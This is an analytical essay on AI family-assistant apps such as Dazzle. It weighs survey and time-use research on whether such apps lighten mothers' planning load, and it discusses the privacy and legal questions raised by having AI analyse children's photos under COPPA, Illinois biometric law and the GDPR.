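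Lovell's husband plans and cooks the meals, and the school calls him first in an emergency. Maple also spares her from answering some of his questions, but she now has to maintain Maple.

### How parents divide the planning now

Daminger interviewed 70 people in 35 couples, all college-educated, married parents of young children. Each person logged every decision they made outside work over 24 hours, and she then asked how those decisions had come about. She reports in Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* that the woman did more of the cognitive labor overall in 26 of the 32 different-sex couples.

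The imbalance was greatest in anticipating and monitoring. Couples usually made decisions together, and they split or shared the search for options more often than they did anticipating or monitoring. For instance, both parents could explain why they had chosen a daycare, but in nearly all cases the woman had started the search and drawn up a shortlist before inviting her husband to visit the finalists. A father in this position may sincerely feel that he shared the work, because he took part in the decision, which was the step both of them could see.

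The order matters for Dazzle because a parent can postpone a decision but can't choose when she remembers that her child's shoes are too small. Daminger thinks anticipating is especially likely to interrupt paid work and leisure. She also suggests that timely reminders could do some of the anticipating, which is close to Mayer's argument.

Her couples were few, well educated and mostly white or Asian, so the study is better evidence of how the work happens than of how common the pattern is. *A typology of US parents' mental loads* (Weeks and Ruppanner, 2024) addresses how common it is with a survey that asked 3,000 American parents who typically handled each of 21 planning tasks. The survey firm Dynata recruited them in February and March 2023, using quotas to match the country's parents on age, sex, ethnicity and education.

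On average, mothers said "mostly me" for 71% of the tasks and fathers for 45%. The difference was much larger for the 15 everyday tasks, such as meals, clothes and appointments, at 79% for mothers and 37% for fathers. For the six tasks concerning money and repairs, it was 65% for fathers and 53% for mothers.

Several of the daily tasks closely resemble what Mayer advertises. Among mothers, 83% said they mostly kept the family calendar, compared with 37% of fathers. The figures were 80% and 36% for researching things like school supplies and shoes, and 79% and 32% for planning events such as birthday parties. An assistant that did these jobs well would relieve more mothers than fathers, even if it didn't make the division of work fairer.

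However, parents don't estimate their own share reliably. Weeks and Ruppanner also asked parents what percentage of their household's total mental work they did. Mothers said 78% on average and fathers 61%, which adds up to 139%. The respondents were not couples, and some were single parents, but single parents made up less than a sixth of the sample and can explain only a little of the excess. Both mothers and fathers also claimed a larger share overall than their answers about particular tasks implied, mothers by 7 percentage points and fathers by 16. Mental work is hard to estimate because people can't see each other planning, and a worry can last a few seconds or all afternoon.

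More recent figures cover parenting tasks in general. Pew Research Center's *For Working Parents, the Boundary Between Work and Family Is Often Blurred* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,242 working parents. In couples where the mother and father both worked full-time, 52% of parents said the mother did more of the day-to-day parenting and 10% said the father did. Even when the mother worked longer hours than the father, parents were twice as likely to say she did more of the parenting as to say he did.

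Among mothers in these couples who split parenting tasks about equally with their partner, 65% were extremely or very satisfied with the arrangement, compared with 22% of those who did more. Other differences between the families could explain part of this gap, but it suggests that many mothers want a partner who does half, and that an app that only shortened everyone's to-do list would leave them dissatisfied.

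### What parents say about AI

Three figures recur in coverage of AI and parenting: 81% of parents use AI for parenting support, two in three say it has reduced their mental load, and about a third have followed its advice over their own instincts. All three appear in one survey, *AI and Parenting*, which the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's ran in April 2026. The respondents were 1,004 American parents of children aged 17 or younger, and about 65% were women.

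The hospital's wording is weaker than some retellings. The hospital says 81% of parents "have used AI to help with parenting tasks", which would include a parent who once asked a chatbot about a rash. Of those parents, 43% used AI weekly and another 15% daily. The most common use was health or medical information (53%), followed by meal planning or grocery lists (49%).

Lurie Children's reports that "2 in 3 parents say AI has reduced their mental load". It has not published the questionnaire, so readers can't tell what the parents were asked, whether they could answer that AI had increased the load, or whether the figure covers everyone or only AI users. If it covers only users, about 54% of all parents surveyed reported a reduction. The hospital also doesn't explain on the page how it found its respondents or whether it adjusted the results to match the population. An outside firm, Digital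 Third Coast, handles press enquiries.

It also does not give separate results for mothers and fathers, which would be the most useful here. Two in three parents could feel relieved because AI had helped mothers most, or because it had helped fathers with the little planning they did.

Parents in the survey estimated that AI saved them an average of 58 minutes a week, or about eight minutes a day. UMass Lowell's *Business Professors Elizabeth J. Altman, Beth Humberd Co-Author Brookings Institution Research Paper* cites American time-use surveys in which women spend about 4.5 hours a day on household management and caregiving, and men about 2.75. The time saved would be roughly 3% of the women's total. If only mothers saved this time, the gap between women and men would shrink by about a twelfth.

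The comparison is rough because the time-use figures aren't limited to parents. Altman also points out that such surveys don't fully capture anticipating, planning and overseeing. A quick reminder may still let a mother stop thinking about the library book for three days, a benefit neither kind of figure would measure.

Lurie Children's also found that 90% of parents believed AI made parenting easier, though half always double-checked its parenting advice and another 41% sometimes did. The checking may be why the saving is so modest. When YouGov (2026) asked more broadly about AI's effects on people's own lives, only 44% of parents with children under 18 expected them to be positive, compared with 27% of other adults. Parents may well like AI for meal plans but worry about what it will do to their jobs.

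### What happened to people's time

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, come closest to measuring hours. They analysed browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024 and sorted websites into leisure uses and productive ones, such as shopping, education and childcare.

The researchers looked at what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and worked out how much of it the chatbot could have helped with. Households that did more of this browsing were more likely to start using ChatGPT later. The researchers then compared how browsing changed from 2022 to 2024 between households that had done more of it in 2021 and those that had done less, allowing for income, age and region. Simply comparing ChatGPT users with everyone else would have been misleading, because someone who loses a job may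 start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without ChatGPT causing the extra browsing.

Leisure browsing grew more in households that ChatGPT could help most, while their time on productive sites did not change. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks more efficient. They estimate that adopting it increased leisure browsing about 4.5-fold (150 log points).

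That estimate is too large to take at face value. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4% of browsing time, and 16% of households had ever used it on a home computer. The estimate comes from dividing a small difference in leisure (about 2.9% for each unit of the researchers' exposure measure) by a small difference in adoption (1.9 percentage points), so a modest error in either changes it a lot. The leisure result is barely statistically significant. Households that visited many educational sites in 2021 may have had children learning at home during the pandemic, and their browsing would have changed anyway. The researchers controlled for the kinds of sites each household visited, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

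Even if the direction of the effect is right, the result is less encouraging for Mayer than it looks. Time on productive tasks did not fall, so the extra leisure must have come from time the researchers couldn't observe, such as time spent on phones, television or chores. If ChatGPT made the productive tasks quicker but people spent just as long on them, families were getting more done in the same time. A mother might welcome that, but she would not feel that she had less to do.

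The data also don't show who benefited. They cover households rather than individuals, so the extra leisure could have gone to a mother, her husband or a teenager. They also leave out phones and end before assistants like Dazzle reached the market.

### Whether assistants will raise the standard

The sociologist Marianne Cooper expects AI to disappoint mothers because of what happened with earlier household technology. "Innovation has not brought about women's liberation," she writes in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?* (*Time*, 2026). She relies mainly on *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's study of how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and other appliances changed housework. Each made a task easier, but people then expected cleaner homes and clothes, and housewives became responsible for more. Washing machines also led many families to do laundry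 at home that they had been sending out.

Cooper thinks digital technology has already repeated the pattern. Women often take the lead in their family's online communications and supervise their children's screen use, and constant connection makes them feel they are never off duty. AI assistants are arriving when mothers hold themselves to very high standards. She is therefore unimpressed by the consulting firm PwC's estimate that AI support for unpaid household work would be worth $330 billion if 40% of people adopted it.

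Suppose planning a party takes four hours and an assistant cuts that to two. A mother who plans the same party saves two hours. But if the app makes it easy to add a theme, a menu and personalised gifts, she may spend the two hours on those, and the other parents in the class may feel obliged to match her. In *How a Virtual Assistant Taught Me to Appreciate Busywork*, a New York Times writer recounts that an assistant called Yohana suggested a window cleaner, a private sports coach and a "stylish and sustainable" Earth Day party, none of which interested her. If Dazzle charges a transaction fee, it would have a financial incentive to make suggestions like these.

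The best reply to Cooper is that a washing machine cleans the towels, but somebody still has to notice that they are dirty. An AI assistant that kept track of such things would take over work that appliances left to mothers. Cowan's history gives reason to worry about how families will use the time saved, but it doesn't prove they will use it the same way again. Higher standards can also be worth the effort, because it is nice to have clean clothes and a child who never misses library day.

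Founders of family assistants also reply that their apps help parents divide the work. Rosaria Di Donna of Familymind told Fast Company Middle East that her app moves knowledge out of one parent's calendar, inbox and brain and into "the whole ecosystem of a family", so everyone can see what needs doing and who does it. Christy Shannon, a co-founder of Ollie, says one parent no longer has to keep reminding the other. If both parents receive the same message about the library book, the father can't claim he wasn't told.

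Many fathers who leave the planning to their wives are able to do it. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Cognitive Contradictions That Shape Who Runs the Household*, Daminger writes that men who struggled to anticipate problems at home often described succeeding in jobs that required that skill. Giving such a man another calendar may not change much, since he presumably already uses one at work.

According to UW–Madison, Daminger advises couples to decide who does what instead of drifting into it. An assistant could help parents carry out a fairer division that they had agreed on. For example, they might make the father responsible for everything to do with the school library and have the reminders go only to his phone. Daminger also wants cheaper and better childcare, because women usually do the work of arranging it, but an assistant can't find a place in a daycare that is full.

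Slaughter and Patel Thompson (2024) are more hopeful than Cooper. They argue that an assistant for caregivers would free time and energy for "empathy, creativity, and connection", and that deciding what to automate would teach families which activities should stay human. Patel Thompson founded a family assistant, so she has a stake in being right. Daminger is less sure that families can so neatly separate the tasks to automate from those that should stay human. In *labor and love*, she writes that household planning is both care and work, and depends on knowing a child's emotions and a spouse's sensitivities. A mother may resent having to choose a present for her son's friend but still want to be the one who gets it right.

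### Asking an app instead of a sister

Abby McCloskey, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist and a mother of young boys, worries that AI will replace the people mothers used to ask for advice. In *AI is changing motherhood for the worse*, McCloskey (2026) recalls asking ChatGPT whether her sons should share a bedroom, a question she would once have asked her sisters and friends. ChatGPT gave her a precise age range within seconds, but she couldn't tell what evidence supported it.

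A sister would have been slower to answer and perhaps no better informed about bedrooms. But she would have known the boys, and the call might have moved on to how McCloskey was doing. AI may remove a little planning, but it may also remove some of the contact that leads other people to help. Mothers who stop asking each other small questions may find it harder to ask for larger favours, such as looking after a sick child for an afternoon.

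McCloskey offers her own experience as evidence, and the surveys she cites add little support. The Lurie Children's figures show that 43% of parents who use AI for parenting have asked it about behaviour, but they don't show whom those parents would have asked otherwise. Some would have called a friend, and others would have searched the web or asked no one. A parent who is awake at two in the morning, or who has no sister, loses nothing by asking a chatbot.

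She also repeats the finding that about a third of parents have followed AI over their instincts. That is less alarming than it sounds, because instincts can be wrong and only 30% of that group, or roughly 9% of the parents surveyed, had done so about health.

McCloskey also complains that supervising children's use of AI adds to the mental load, and says this work falls disproportionately on mothers. She cites a survey by the research firm Count on Mothers in which 63% of mothers were concerned about unsafe or inappropriate content and only 8% saw no risk. Lurie Children's found, however, that 55% of parents whose children used AI said the children did so unsupervised. McCloskey accepts that AI can ease drudgery such as meal plans, schedules and remembering class parties, and says she appreciates its help with her own grocery list, but she argues that it may add more worry than it removes.

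### Why men came first

Mayer's remark that Dazzle's early adopters were men fits an old pattern in technology. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, found that men were about 6.7 percentage points more likely than women to use generative AI, even after adjusting for occupation, income and education. Male and female users saved about the same share of their time, so women apparently weren't avoiding the tools because they worked less well for them.

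Early users can also differ from later ones. ChatGPT's first users were mostly men too, but by September 2025 mothers were using AI as a personal assistant for the unseen work of raising children, according to Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025). Dazzle was still invitation-only when Mayer spoke, and a technology founder's first invitations may well reach more men than women. Her remark therefore doesn't show that mothers have rejected the app.

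If most of Dazzle's users are men, the favourable response she reports from users is weak evidence that the app lightens a mother's load. Gerut gives no figures for the remark and doesn't say how many of the men are fathers, or what they ask the app to do. A father who uses Dazzle to plan a birthday party his wife would otherwise have planned saves her more work than she would save by planning it with the app herself, but he saves her none if he uses it to book his own flights.

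### What would settle it

Researchers would need to study both parents in the same family, and *Beyond Time* (2025) is a good starting point. It combines diaries from both partners with questions about who feels responsible for organising the household, how tired it makes them and how often it interferes with their paid work.

A trial could assign couples at random to three groups. The first would get a shared calendar without AI, and the second would get an AI assistant to use however they liked. The third would get the same assistant, but first agree which parent was responsible for each task and have it send reminders only to that parent. Before the trial and after six months, both parents would keep diaries and say who handled each of Weeks and Ruppanner's 21 tasks. The diaries should include time spent setting up the assistant, correcting it and checking its work.

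The researchers would need about 400 couples in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one hour a week, assuming the change in mothers' weekly planning time varied between families with a standard deviation of five hours. They should also count parties, clubs and purchases to see whether families raised their standards, as Cowan would predict. And they should ask how often each parent asked friends or relatives for advice.

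If mothers in the second group spent less time planning but still did the same share of it, Mayer would be right about time and her critics about fairness. If only mothers in the third group did a smaller share, the agreement between the parents would be the main reason.

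## Whose decision is it to share a child's photos?

An assistant that works from a camera roll depends on pictures of people who never installed it. In Mayer's case, these people include her twin daughters and probably classmates and cousins who were nearby. Most of the backlash was about feeling rather than consent. But even if the daughter had loved her birthday slide, someone would still have had to decide to let a company's software study years of pictures of her.

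### What a parent may decide

Parents choose a child's school and doctor, and they have always kept the family photos. Many now store them with Apple or Google, whose software already groups faces. Mayer could say that Dazzle only adds better search to a photo library she already owns, and that she used the result for teachers who had asked for it. A five-year-old can't weigh a privacy policy, so an adult has to decide for her, and her parents usually know her best and care about her most.

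The opposing view is that Dazzle builds a profile from photos rather than just storing them. Several thousand photos may reveal much more about a girl than one does, including her friends, her illnesses and where she spends most Saturdays. In a demonstration that Antipov describes, the app inferred from Mayer's photos that her family liked escape rooms, and suggested new ones. That inference was harmless, but it was about the whole family, and only one of them was the user.

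The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity" helps explain why this might matter even if nobody new sees the photos. She argues that people share information with expectations that depend on the setting, and that moving it to another setting can violate those expectations even if it was never secret. A teacher who sends parents a class photo expects them to look at it and keep it, but probably doesn't expect a company to work out from it who is friends with whom.

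The legal scholar Stacey Steinberg identifies a further difficulty in *Sharenting* (2017), named after a common word for parents posting about their children. Parents are supposed to guard a child's information, but they are also the people most likely to give it away. If a parent wants to use the app, the child has nobody else to refuse on her behalf.

The objection is stronger for other people's children, because Mayer's authority over her daughters doesn't extend to their classmates. She told Semafor that a camera roll reveals relationships, so it also reveals information about other people. Her earlier contacts app raised a similar problem. It used outside data to fill in contacts' details, according to SiliconANGLE, and those contacts had not necessarily signed up.

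A mother who refuses to install the app keeps her own pictures of her child out of it, but other parents can still upload photos that include her child. Suppose 5% of parents use such an app and give it every photo, and each of the 24 other families in a class has one parent who might do so. The chance that at least one of them uploads the class photo is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

### What Dazzle promises

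Mayer told the *Fortune* conference that users can give Dazzle full, partial or no access to their photos, and that it immediately discards sensitive images, according to Gerut. Partial access gives parents real control, since they choose individual pictures and could leave out every class photo. But sorting through 20,000 pictures is a chore people want an assistant to spare them, so many will probably grant full access.

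The promise about sensitive images is weaker than it sounds. Antipov, who summarises Dazzle's privacy policy and public statements, writes that the company tries to recognise such images automatically and deletes the ones it finds from its servers, which means the pictures are uploaded first. If a library contained 200 sensitive pictures and the filter caught 95% of them, ten would remain. Neither Gerut nor Antipov reports what Dazzle counts as sensitive. The definition presumably covers a passport scan but may not cover a photo of a child outside her school.

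Dazzle says it does not sell personal data or share it for targeted advertising or for training public models. This wording does not rule out training its own models. Google similarly promises not to use people's personal data in Google Photos to train generative AI "outside of Google Photos", which does not rule out training AI within the service. Dazzle may use outside cloud and AI suppliers for some of its processing, and says its contracts forbid them to train models on the data.

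Dazzle may keep copies in encrypted backups for some time after a user deletes an account, though Antipov doesn't say how long. According to Apple's *Photos & Privacy*, iPhone owners can change an app's access to their photos at any time and can remove the location from a picture. Withdrawing access stops the app from reading the library, but doesn't by itself erase what the company has already copied. It is also unclear what happens to the conclusions the app has drawn from a photo. A note that a girl likes snakes, for example, could remain after the photo and its numerical version are deleted.

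Neither Gerut nor Antipov explains what Dazzle's human agents can see. An agent buying shoes for a child needs her size and an address, but doesn't need the family's photos. Google is more specific about its own service and says people don't review responses unless the user gives feedback or the company has to deal with abuse.

Dazzle also connects to other companies' AI agents, including Claude and Codex, which can then use information Dazzle has gathered from the photos. A parent who turns on this connection may be passing information about a child to a second company with its own privacy terms.

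All these assurances are made to the user. Neither account mentions a separate rule for children's pictures or a way for another family to have its child removed. Apple's App Store privacy label could not fill these gaps. Developers write the labels themselves, and the labels list the types of data an app collects and why, not how long a company keeps a photo or whose children are in it.

Dazzle could protect other children by ignoring every face the parent had not named. But it would first have to analyse a stranger's face, at least briefly, to find out that the person was not in the family. Whether even that brief analysis needs consent depends on the law.

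### One class photo under three laws

Suppose a mother gives an AI assistant a photo of her daughter's class of 25, and it analyses all 25 faces without anyone asking the other 24 families for permission.

The main US law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), probably does not apply to Mayer's upload. COPPA requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. It covers services directed to children and services that actually know a user is a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, says in its guidance that the law does not cover information about children that a company collects from parents or other adults.

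The FTC strengthened the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes facial templates, and companies may not keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate consent to disclose it to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Critics of a photo assistant would want these protections, but they too apply only to information that comes from a child. If the daughter uploaded the class photo herself to a service that knew she was ten, the company would need consent from her parent but not from the other 24 families.

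Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 could help them more. It has no minimum age and does not depend on who supplied the picture. It counts a "scan of hand or face geometry" as a biometric identifier, but not a photo alone. A company that collects one must first explain in writing why it is doing so and for how long, and get a written release from the person or their legally authorised representative. If the class were in Chicago, the mother could sign for her daughter but not for the other 24 children. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so this one photo could cost the company $24,000 or $120,000. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted only once.

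People who never used a photo service have sued under this law, with mixed results. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago allowed a claim by a man whose picture someone else had uploaded. Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million to settle claims over face grouping in Google Photos, including those of Illinois residents who only appeared in a user's pictures. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a man who did not use Facebook but whose friends had posted photos of him. Facebook had turned his face into numbers to compare it with users' faces, and the court found that those numbers could not identify him.

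That ruling may help explain how Dazzle can recognise people and still say it creates no biometric identifiers. If its software compares a classmate's face with the daughter's, finds no match and deletes the numbers, the company could argue that it never identified the classmate. The argument would be weaker if the app kept the classmate's pictures grouped under her name.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the mother and the company differently. Article 2 exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity", which should cover a mother who keeps a class photo on her phone. But companies that provide the means for such activity are not exempt, according to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation. If the company offers its service to people in the EU, it therefore needs a lawful reason to process each child's data.

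Its contract with the mother gives it no such reason for the other 24 children. The company might rely on its "legitimate interests", but it would have to weigh those against each person's rights, "in particular where the data subject is a child". If it processed the faces to identify particular children, the stricter rules for biometric data would apply. A legitimate interest would not be enough, and the company would usually need explicit consent. The GDPR also requires it to tell the other families that it has the data, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A company that doesn't know who the children are might well claim this exception.

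The mother loses her own exemption if she posts the photo publicly. The EU's highest court decided in *Lindqvist* (2003) that putting people's details on a public web page was not a household activity. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to remove pictures of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest after their mother objected, because the court could not be sure that strangers had no access to them.

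These laws mostly concern what a company or a stranger may do, but France also regulates parents. Since 2024, its civil code has required parents to protect their child's image rights together and to involve the child according to age and maturity. A ten-year-old would not get a veto, but her parents should at least talk to her about sharing her photos.

### Leaks and enforcement

Experts in the *New York Times* report on family assistants warned that such apps can expose children's private data and make mistakes, according to the AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' copy. The summary includes no experts' names or examples, so it is weak evidence of how likely a leak is. Still, an assistant that reads school emails and calendars may hold data showing where a child will be on Thursday afternoon, which would make a leak worse than one from an ordinary photo album.

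Older apps have exposed families' data. In 2019 TechCrunch reported that Family Locator, which let relatives follow each other's movements, had left a database on the internet that anyone could open without a password. The database held the real-time locations of more than 238,000 people, and some families had named places such as a child's school.

The enforcement case closest to Dazzle's business involved Ever, a photo storage app from Everalbum. The FTC alleged in 2021 that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, when it was on by default for most of them. The company had also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop its own recognition software, and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those pictures and the models it had trained on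 users' photos.

The FTC brought the case under its general power to stop deceptive practices. It could use the same power against a photo assistant that broke its promises about children's pictures, even where COPPA didn't apply. But that power works best against a company that has made a specific promise. If Dazzle had promised nothing about other people's children, it would be hard to show that it had deceived anyone about them.

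### What children think of being posted

Mayer herself disclosed much of what the public learned about her daughter. She told the *Times* about the slide, and her reply on X, which Constantin quotes, gave both girls' names, their school year and their birthday. Anyone who knew their age could work out their full date of birth, which is useful to identity thieves. Mayer was defending herself against strangers who had called her a bad mother, and the details about the kindergarten projects helped her case, but the names and birthday did not.

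Hinchliffe's interview doesn't mention whether Mayer asked her daughters before telling the story. Research suggests many children would want to be asked. Moser, Chen and Schoenebeck (2017) surveyed 331 pairs of parents and children aged 10 to 17 for *Parents' and Children's Preferences about Parents Sharing about Children on Social Media*. Parents and children largely agreed about how much parents posted, but children thought parents should ask permission more often than parents thought they should. Parents also believed they asked more often than their children remembered.

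The children minded flattering posts much less than embarrassing ones. By that standard, "empathetic, creative and an animal lover" is safe enough. The snake denomizer is harder to judge, because a ten-year-old might be proud of it or hate the whole country knowing about it. Her mother would do better to ask her than to guess. *Not at the Dinner Table* (2016), a survey of 249 families by Hiniker, Schoenebeck and Kientz, found that about twice as many children as parents worried about relatives oversharing online, so parents may underestimate how much it bothers their children.

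These children were talking about posts that other people could see. Some might not mind software searching their mother's phone, and others might find it creepier than a post because they could not see what the software had concluded. A parent could find out how a ten-year-old feels by showing her the app's description of her before sending it to anyone, and letting her correct it or take things out. The parent would still have to ask the parents of any other children in the pictures.
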